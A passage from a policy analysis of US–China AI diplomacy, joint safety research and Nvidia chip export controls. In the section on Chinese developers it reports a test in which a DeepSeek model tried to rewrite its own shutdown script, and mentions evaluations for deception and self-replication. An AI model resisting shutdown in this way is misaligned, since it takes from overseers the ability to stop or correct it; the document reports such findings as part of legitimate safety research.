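Sceptics say that Beijing uses safety talks to seek relief from chip controls. The Geneva talks support this claim, as does the decision to put the new dialogue under the trade negotiations. But the strongest evidence would be a US concession, and the talks have not visibly produced one so far. Washington loosened its rules for the Nvidia H200 in January 2026, four months before the two sides agreed to resume talking about AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips and overseas data centres. Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks when he met Trump. Supporters of the talks need not favour concessions on chips. Singer, for example, wants the talks to succeed but rejects any deal that would exchange chips for safety promises.

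This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because China may simply have been protecting its trade truce with the United States. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries are observing a truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and Beijing had little reason to upset it over one more American rule. The dialogue has not yet gone through a month of bad relations between the two countries.

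The second objection is that China will suspend the talks when they are most needed. It has repeatedly broken off military contacts, but its record on AI is better than that history suggests. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but Xi still agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons four months later. The only long gap in the AI talks followed a change of government in Washington.

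The sentence survived because two presidents wanted it, and the present arrangement is weak because it also depends on two presidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a channel should be designed on the assumption that there will be one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had such a habit: naval officers ran an annual review, which continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The AI dialogue has so far relied on a Treasury Secretary and a series of summits.

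Finally, the sceptics point out that nobody can verify any of this. An inspector could not tell from outside whether a missile force lets software make the final decision, and the governments have not proposed letting anyone inside. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the talks. A warning about an accident needs no inspection, because the country that receives it can look for the accident. Each country can run a shared test on its own models. The sentence on nuclear weapons is largely self-enforcing, because a leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would give up his own power and endanger everyone.

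The objection is much stronger against the rule that Bessent described. An army that lets its drones pick their own targets may win battles against one that waits for a human, so both sides would be tempted to cheat, and neither could detect the other's cheating by satellite. Promises that are easy to keep need less checking but also change less, and everything both governments have put in writing about AI so far is easy to keep.

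## Does joint safety research make a rival safer or stronger?

Supporters of joint safety research hope that Chinese companies will adopt methods that Chinese scientists helped to create. They also hope that scientists who have worked together will believe each other's warnings, and that an accident harming both countries will become less likely.

Opponents fear that joint safety research will make Chinese models more capable or give away American secrets. Bucknall and colleagues give an example that supports the first fear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones rated highly. Safety researchers helped invent the method to get AI to do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

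Safety methods can also help censors, because the training that teaches a model to refuse help with a biological weapon can teach it to refuse questions about Tiananmen. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports scientific dialogue on catastrophic risks, but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

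### Who already works together

American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and has remained so since. But Americans write a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

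The safety figures end in 2022, about when the United States began restricting AI chips, because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. They also can't show whether a Chinese company changed anything because of a joint paper.

Contact with China has advanced AI itself. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train AI models with many more layers. Developers everywhere used it, so the United States benefited too. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

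### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways cooperation on AI safety might backfire. It could advance the world's most capable AI systems, help the rival more than it helps the country doing the sharing, expose secrets from other fields (such as the weak points of a power grid), or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

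| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

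No rating is higher than "moderate". The ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions. Some take part in unofficial talks with Chinese scientists, so they may be inclined to think cooperation can be made safe. The researchers did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting AI incidents. The two governments need such a standard because they agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for incidents without defining "incident." Specialists from both countries would decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and which details to pass on to whom. They would write down what both sides already know, so the work wouldn't improve anyone's models. They could leave out anything secret, and neither side would get access to the other's systems.

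A political risk remains, because governments and companies use standards to favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, after which WTO rules provided a justification for imposing them on foreign companies in China. They consider this the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

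Shared infrastructure is at the other end of the ranking. Suppose the two countries built a computing centre for safety experiments on large models. A scientist could use the same chips to train a more capable model, and Chinese users might gain access to hardware that export controls deny them. Engineers might have to reveal how existing national systems work in order to connect them, and either side could tamper with the equipment. Sharing would offer some protection, since each country would be more likely to notice what the other was doing.

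But these ratings cover very different projects. Inspect, a free program from the British government's AI Security Institute for testing models, also counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues think it probably exposes no sensitive national systems. Evaluations vary just as much. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. So a scientist who explains how to bring out a model's full abilities for a test may also be explaining how to improve it. A test for false or biased answers carries much less risk. A government would do better to review each project than to approve or ban a whole area.

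Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, which also limits how much safer they can make anyone. Verification methods look more worth working on together. They let one country check another's claims, for example about how much computing power a developer used to train a model, and most of them do nothing to improve the model. Publishing a paper can't replace joint work here, because neither government is likely to trust a checking tool that the other designed alone. The obvious danger is a hidden flaw that makes cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

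### What the two governments allow

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, the month they opened diplomatic relations. It gives government agencies a framework for joint projects but doesn't fund research. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health researchers followed about 250,000 pregnancies in China and found that folic acid pills sharply reduced birth defects such as spina bifida.

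The two governments used to renew the agreement about every five years. When it came due in August 2023, critics in Congress argued that it had helped China's industry and armed forces, and the Biden administration extended it for only six months at a time. It lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to August, with new rules on sharing data and protecting researchers.

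The State Department said the new version of the agreement covers only basic research and does not support "critical and emerging technologies". A February 2024 White House list of such technologies includes AI and, under that heading, methods for improving AI safety. If agencies follow the list, they can't use the agreement for joint work on AI safety, even though the two presidents have since agreed to discuss the subject.

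University scientists don't need the agreement to write a paper together, and American export rules generally exempt published research. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration also created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards. So shared protocols, the area with the lowest risk ratings, also have one of the clearest legal routes.

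Other kinds of contact became harder in 2025. In April the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China from its restricted databases of genetic and health information. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, though Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. The House passed a defence bill that would have denied federal research money to scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions, but Congress left that provision out of the final law.

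China has also set limits. In 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end the release of open-weight models.

### What Chinese developers now do

In May 2024 Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, joined Western companies in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. That December, 17 companies signed a set of commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that by early 2025, plans for China's technical standards covered risks from frontier models.

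Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the most detailed tests. In July 2025, it worked with Concordia AI to release a framework for managing frontier risks, along with a report of about 100 pages on roughly 20 Chinese and Western models. The findings resembled those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. The laboratory's February 2026 update to the tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, and AI systems that change in unsafe ways as they add to their own memory and tools.

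Official testing has been less steady. When CAICT introduced a safety benchmark in April 2024, the tests included whether models sought power. By early 2025, the published results covered only hallucination, which is when a model makes things up (ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). CAICT added frontier risks in a new version in February 2026 (AI Safety in China), but it has published most companies' results anonymously (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). By July 2026, another state-led benchmark was being developed to test for problems such as data leaks and hallucination (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

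Chinese AI companies publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 models, and only nine of those had results at or before launch. The count includes years when models were much weaker, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. DIGITIMES relays a report that DeepSeek quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. It also cites experts who think Chinese companies keep such results private because officials are watchful and bad news could hurt market confidence.

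DeepSeek became more open on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how the result determines whether it may publish the weights:

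- If the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can release it after the usual safety tests.
- If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek must analyse the risks further, reduce them and get approval from an internal committee.
- If it matches the best models anywhere, including those that companies keep on their own servers, DeepSeek must also document that the model is well short of its "red lines", the outcomes it considers unacceptable.

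DeepSeek also tests open-weight candidates without the filters it uses on its website, because people who download a model won't have them. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The policy's first two levels depend on what other companies have released, which is a weakness. If a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release a stronger one of its own with fewer checks. DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself.

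### Would they have done this anyway?

Contact with foreign scientists may have contributed to these changes, but Chinese developers could also have learned from published work, responded to their own regulators or acted to protect their businesses.

Some Western work on AI safety is already available in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* tracked four prominent Western essays and found all of them freely accessible on the mainland. Discussions of one, "The Adolescence of Technology", drew nearly 280,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lists among its references Britain's Inspect program, which anyone can download without meeting its developers.

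The best evidence for personal contact concerns Z.AI. In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for managing the risks of open-weight models. The framework thanks participants in workshops in Paris and Shanghai and lists Stephen Casper, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, among its reviewers. Foreign specialists therefore commented on a document that a leading Chinese developer helped to write. But the guidelines also draw heavily on published reports, and Z.AI had already shown an interest in safety by signing the Seoul commitments two years earlier. The document doesn't show which ideas came from the workshops, or whether Z.AI follows the guidelines.

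International debate probably influenced the list of dangers in DeepSeek's policy, and Chinese law probably influenced its internal committee. The policy refers to red lines from the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose categories resemble those in Western safety policies. The committee has at least seven members, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Chinese research-ethics rules in force since December 2023 require the same minimum.

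Liu notes that on 18 November OpenAI described pausing some internal training for safety reasons, and that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's proposal probably didn't prompt DeepSeek's policy, because DeepSeek is unlikely to have written and approved the policy in three days. But the timing doesn't rule out earlier influences. China's own regulator had warned about loss of control in September, and American companies had been publishing similar policies since 2023.

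| If the main cause was | One would expect | The evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with foreign scientists | Companies with more contact to change sooner, and to use methods that nobody had published | Z.AI had contact and acted, but it may have sought contact because it already cared |
| Published research | Companies without contact to adopt the same methods | Chinese reports cite Western tools and papers |
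| Chinese regulation | Companies to do what regulators ask, soon after they ask | DeepSeek's committee fits the ethics rules, but its risk categories go beyond content control |
| Self-interest | Private tests for problems that could hurt the business, with few published results | Few companies publish results, and DeepSeek reportedly tested in private |

Researchers could get better evidence by taking SemiAnalysis's count of which models have published results and adding which companies had sent staff to foreign workshops, and when. Suppose the companies that took part went from publishing results for 2 percent of their models to 10 percent, while the others went from 1 percent to 5 percent. The first group's gain would be 4 percentage points larger, and contact might account for the difference. That estimate could still be too high, because companies that care about safety are more likely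 to attend. Organisers with too few places could remove this bias by choosing among interested companies by lottery.

Another way to test whether contact matters is to see whether safety work falls behind at companies when travel limits keep their researchers from meeting foreigners. If it keeps improving at the same rate, those companies probably have other reasons for doing it. Chinese safety work expanded during the two years without official talks, which suggests that it didn't depend on them, though unofficial meetings continued throughout.

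Joint safety research is worthwhile only if the safety it adds beyond what published papers provide outweighs the harm from making a rival more capable. Suppose joint work lowers the yearly chance of a Chinese AI accident from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and such an accident would do the United States 1,000 units of harm. The work then prevents an average of 1 unit of harm a year. If it also strengthens Chinese models in a way that does 0.4 units of harm a year, it is still worthwhile. But if Chinese developers would have got 80 percent of the safety benefit from published papers, joint work prevents only 0.2 units. If the extra capability comes from know-how that nobody would have published, the harm stays at 0.4 and the joint work does more harm than good. This is a reason to publish most safety research openly and reserve joint projects for things that need both countries, such as verification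 tools.

### From scientists to rules

The trade record shows that Chinese people with more outside contact held more liberal views, but the Party did not adopt more liberal policies. Chinese researchers who come to worry about losing control of AI could likewise find that their government and employers have other priorities.

Chinese AI safety researchers are closer to the relevant decisions than young graduates with liberal views, who had no part in writing China's election law. The director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, chairs the national working group on AI safety standards. A company can also adopt a testing policy without waiting for the Party to change its mind.

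The priorities of the state and the companies still limit what those scientists can achieve. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter and that regulators focused on politically sensitive content. According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The regulator's September warning suggests that official attention is growing, but it does not require companies to act.

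If compliance drives Chinese safety work, a foreign scientist can probably do more by helping to shape a Chinese standard than by persuading a company's researchers, because a standard can reach companies that never sent anyone to a workshop. But Chinese officials decide what goes into the standard, and a regulator that cares most about political content may adopt foreign methods for controlling models and leave out tests for catastrophic risks.

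## Does selling AI chips to China buy influence?

Selling chips is the riskiest of the three strategies, because a chip adds to China's computing power whether or not the United States gets anything in return. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington licensed almost 880,000 AI chips for sale to Chinese companies. Very few seem to have arrived, and the main obstacle appears to be the Chinese government.

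### How the rules changed

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls in October 2022. They covered chips above certain speed limits, along with the machines needed to make advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made slower chips that fell just under the limits. A year later the administration tightened the limits to cover those too, and Nvidia designed a still slower chip, the H20.

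In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China by requiring a licence. Nvidia said it could otherwise have sold $8 billion worth in a single quarter (Newsio, 2025). The administration reversed the decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over rare earth magnets (Trivium China, *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China*, 2025).

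In December 2025, Trump went much further and offered "approved customers" in China the H200, which does more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. MeriTalk reports that he wanted a 25 percent share for the United States and that he said Xi had responded positively. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government charges a 25 percent import tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

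The January 2026 rule that carried out this decision covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This measure combines the number of calculations a chip does each second with their precision. An H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The White House had said in November 2025 that it was not interested in selling them to Beijing, The National (2025) reported.

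Chinese companies could still rent newer chips abroad. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres requires a licence if a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American.

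The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also helped tighten the chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

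### Three arguments for selling

Lutnick has put the dependence argument most bluntly. He said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The United States sells chips somewhat better than those China can make.
2. Chinese developers buy them and write their software for them.
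3. Switching to Chinese chips becomes slow and expensive, so they keep buying.
4. China's government avoids acts that might cost it the supply.

Lutnick described the first three steps. Without the fourth, the policy brings in money but no influence.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, made a different argument the same day. He wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, as Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, records. Huang argues this too:

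1. Chinese companies buy American chips instead of Huawei's.
2. Huawei earns less, and has fewer customers to find faults and write software for its chips.
3. Its chips improve more slowly.
4. Developers in China and elsewhere stay on American technology.

This argument doesn't require China to change its behaviour. It is a plan for weakening a competitor.

The third argument treats looser controls as a payment:

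1. Washington offers China more chips, or better ones, in return for stated safety measures.
2. Beijing wants the chips enough to agree.
3. Washington can check whether China keeps its side.
4. If China doesn't, Washington stops the sales, and Beijing knows in advance that it will.

Public opponents of such a deal are easier to find than supporters. Singer calls it "chips for safety" and says the idea was rejected in 2024.

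The first and third arguments share a limit. To keep buying American chips, China would give up no more than the advantage they have over its own, and that advantage is also what the sale adds to Chinese AI. Suppose the chips are worth 10 units to China, and stronger Chinese AI does the United States 6 units of harm. If Washington asks in return for a safety measure that is worth 8 to the United States and leaves China 5 worse off, the United States comes out 2 ahead and China 5 ahead. Without a demand, China gains 10 and the United States loses 6, minus whatever Nvidia and the Treasury earn.

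In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed limiting the harm by selling China only chips marginally better than those it mass-produces, and holding its total computing power to 10 percent of America's. This would carry less risk than tying sales to whatever counts as America's fourth-best chip. But chips only marginally better than its own would give China little reason to behave differently, and enforcing the cap would require counting China's chips, including smuggled ones.

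### What China did with the offer

If the dependence argument is right, Chinese companies should buy American chips as long as those chips are better. They wanted the H20, but within weeks of Lutnick's remark Beijing told large technology companies to stop ordering it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese leaders had found the word "addicted" insulting.

Poor quality doesn't explain the order. In July the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had objected to the sales because the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make.

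After China walked away, Washington improved its offer, which a seller with real leverage doesn't usually have to do. In July Lutnick said China would get only America's "fourth best" chip, but by January it could apply for what The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second most powerful.

The H200 sold little better in China. Nvidia had sold none there by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese buyers, but no chips had arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld report.

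H200 sales to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Those sales were therefore below $1 billion, since the company's total revenue that quarter was about $96 billion. If each chip sold for $30,000, Nvidia shipped at most about 32,000, under 4 percent of the number Washington had licensed. In November, Nvidia assumed in its forecast for the next quarter that it would sell no data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

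Treasury Secretary Bessent described this in November as "a paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. The licence records suggest that customers were still interested, however. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked permission to send China 3.4 million chips. The Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The approvals are listed as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

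Exporters may ask for more than they expect to sell, so 3.4 million probably overstates the demand. But Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s it had licences for. Smuggling also suggests that there is demand. Many Chinese companies apparently want American chips, but their government is holding them back.

The second and third steps of the dependence argument are about developers, who seem to behave roughly as Lutnick expected. The fourth is about the government, which foresaw the dependence and acted to prevent it.

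### Did earlier controls spoil the market?

Huang says Washington gave up China's dependence on Nvidia's chips before trying to use it. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports his claim that the company's share then fell to zero.

The timing largely supports him. Beijing had wanted to replace foreign chips for years. It created a national chip fund in 2014 and announced self-sufficiency targets in 2015, yet Chinese AI companies kept buying from Nvidia because its chips were better. After October 2022 they could no longer count on deliveries, which gave them their own reason to replace foreign chips. Beijing also increased its support. In December 2025 it was considering incentives of up to $70 billion for the domestic industry, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Particle News.

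But China's years of near-total dependence are not evidence that dependence buys influence. Washington never told Beijing what China had to do to keep the chips coming. When Washington finally used its position, it cut off the supply and offered no terms for restoring it. So nobody knows what China would have conceded in 2021 to avoid the controls.

The strategy also contradicts itself, because it needs Chinese companies to trust the supply of chips enough to build on it and the Chinese government to fear losing it. If expectations about future trade matter as much as Copeland thinks, a government that expects a cut-off will spend heavily to escape dependence. Lutnick encouraged that expectation when he announced the strategy's aim on television.

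Even a successful chip embargo would work slowly. Germany faced a crisis within months when Russian gas stopped, because it burned the gas as it arrived. A data centre keeps running on the chips it already has, so an embargo only slows the growth of a country's computing power.

The weak sales of 2026 are therefore strong evidence against trying to make China dependent on American chips now, whichever side is to blame for them. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the 2022 controls, so Huang may be right about the past, but that wouldn't bring back the Chinese buyers of 2021.

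Some of China's dependence on American chips may have moved abroad. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the chairman cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Chinese company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less need to buy H200s for use in China. If H200 orders jump after the new rule cuts off these rentals, that would show that Chinese developers were more dependent on American chips than the sales figures suggested.

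### Huang and Amodei

Huang said in his written testimony to the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), so he doesn't argue for selling China everything. But he doubts that withholding older chips achieves much. In May 2026 he said that China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*).

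Huang gave his reasons in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Jensen Huang*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk). He said China has plentiful electricity, so it can make up for slower chips by running more of them. It also has a large share of the world's AI researchers, he argued, and most progress in AI comes from better methods. Huang worries that Chinese developers, whose open models are used worldwide, will design them to run best on Huawei's chips. Countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East would then have a reason to buy from Huawei too. He also thinks it is essential for American and Chinese researchers to discuss what AI should not be used for.

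Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he said in July 2026. He has long regarded chips as the main thing Chinese developers lack. When DeepSeek produced a strong model with relatively few chips, he argued in a January 2025 essay that this didn't show export controls had failed, because a company with more chips could apply the same methods and get further.

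Patel put a version of this case to Huang. He argued that Anthropic was able to hold back its Mythos model while software companies repaired the flaws the model had found, because an American developer had built such a model first. He added that chips determine how many copies of a model an attacker can run, and that a million copies are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to train such a model.

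Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. They disagree on a fairly narrow factual question, which is whether China would get an equivalent chip from Huawei or go without if the United States withheld one.

### Would sales hold Huawei back?

Each H200 that reaches China probably takes a sale from Huawei if Huawei has chips it can't sell. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the H200 adds to China's total supply of chips without reducing Huawei's income.

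The available numbers support the second possibility. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if its output has tripled since, companies sought licences for more than five times as many American chips. Patel estimated that Chinese chips have between a third and a half of an H200's performance, so the gap in computing power is even wider. Huawei's manufacturer also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, so it can't close the gap quickly.

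Huang disputes this. He told Patel that Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped millions of chips. If he is right, the argument for selling to China to take customers from Huawei gets stronger, but the argument that sales make China dependent gets weaker, since China then has a real alternative. Both arguments can hold only if Huawei is strong enough to threaten Nvidia but too weak to replace it, which is possible but a narrow range.

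Huang's point about software is stronger. Patel said that American labs already run their models on chips from several makers, though he granted this takes a lot of work. Huang answered that the models don't run better that way. A Chinese developer that spends a year adapting its software to Huawei's chips may not switch back. But Washington can't prevent this by offering H200s if Beijing tells the developer not to buy them.

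### What restriction has achieved

Restricting chip sales is also a strategic bet, and the officials who chose it defined success no more precisely than Clinton did. They wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI, especially for military use. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, but he gave no figure or date for that lead.

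Estimates of where China stands differ widely. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2025), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, makes one of the firmest claims that the controls have worked. The six-to-nine-month figure in the table comes from a senators' letter cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

| Who and when | What they estimated |
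|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year |
| Moolenaar, December 2025 | China is far behind in total computing power, and evidence suggests that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea |
| Patel, April 2026 | China can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has |
| Huang, April 2026 | Huawei has shipped millions of chips; the United States has 100 times the computing power of any other country |
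| US senators, November 2026 | China's frontier AI is six to nine months behind |
| Bessent, November 2026 | China's chips are probably "many years behind" |

None of these people is neutral, but even Huang's figures put China far behind in computing power. The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by three quarters each year, a country with a tenth of the computing power would reach that ability about 20 months later (4 to the power 1.66 is 10, and 1.66 years is about 20 months). If the senators' figure is right, Chinese developers are avoiding more than half of that delay. They learn from published research and from American models, and they may concentrate their chips on a few projects. Some also use chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them.

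The controls may therefore limit how many people and programs can use Chinese AI at once more than they limit how good the best Chinese model is. That is valuable against an attack that depends on running a million copies of a model, but less so against a single dangerous model whose weights anyone can download.

It is also hard to say how much of the gap in chips the controls caused, because American companies were already ahead in 2022 and have since spent enormous sums on data centres. Statements by Chinese developers are better evidence. Patel cites DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen models as saying that a shortage of computing power is what holds them back. They have no reason to make American policy look effective, though they might hope that complaining would help change it.

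#### Smuggled chips

Huang told the Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he gave no number. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that is right, and if most were two or three times as powerful as Huawei's best chips, smugglers may have supplied China with more computing power in 2024 than Huawei could make in 2025.

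The range is too wide for anyone to judge whether enforcement is improving. Nvidia has begun using software to help detect diverted chips, and says its expanded programme will cover more than 100,000 chips in data centres outside the United States. Congress is considering requiring location trackers. These would help enforce the controls, but would also work against the dependence strategy by giving Beijing another reason to tell companies not to buy American chips.

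#### What it costs

Restricting chip sales to China has so far not visibly hurt American industry, despite predictions that it would do so by closing off a market that Huang valued at $50 billion. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose 110 percent in a year to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, with little contribution from China. Chips have been scarce, so one sold to China might otherwise have gone to an American customer. American Compass, a conservative think tank, makes this argument against the sales, citing shortages in packaging and memory. The January rule addresses this concern on paper by requiring exporters to certify that no American order will be delayed.

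The larger loss may come later. If Huawei uses its protected market to build chips as good as Nvidia's, the United States will have lost both its sales and its ability to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The figures available in 2026 aren't enough to tell whether that will happen, or whether it would have happened anyway.

### Computers and satellites in the 1990s

Washington has loosened export controls on China before, for reasons much like Huang's. From January 1996, the Clinton administration let American companies sell fairly powerful computers to civilian buyers in China without a licence. It argued that foreign competitors would soon sell similar machines and that American companies needed the exports to stay ahead. GAO later found that the main study behind the decision contained little evidence that foreign machines were available.

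Chinese customers bought hundreds of the computers. In 1997 one made by Sun Microsystems turned up at a military institute in Changsha, and the company got it back. Congress then required exporters to give notice before such sales. But ordinary computers kept getting faster, and successive presidents raised the speed at which the rule applied until it covered few machines.

Supercomputers are a fair test of how much China depended on American chips. In 2010 a Chinese military university built the world's fastest supercomputer with chips from Intel and Nvidia. In 2015 the United States blocked sales to that university and several supercomputing centres, saying they were involved in work on nuclear weapons. The university had to delay an upgrade, but a year later China unveiled a new world's fastest supercomputer, which ran on processors designed in China. Its designers had started long before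 the ban, so the ban didn't prompt the project, and decades of buying American chips hadn't stopped China from preparing to do without them.

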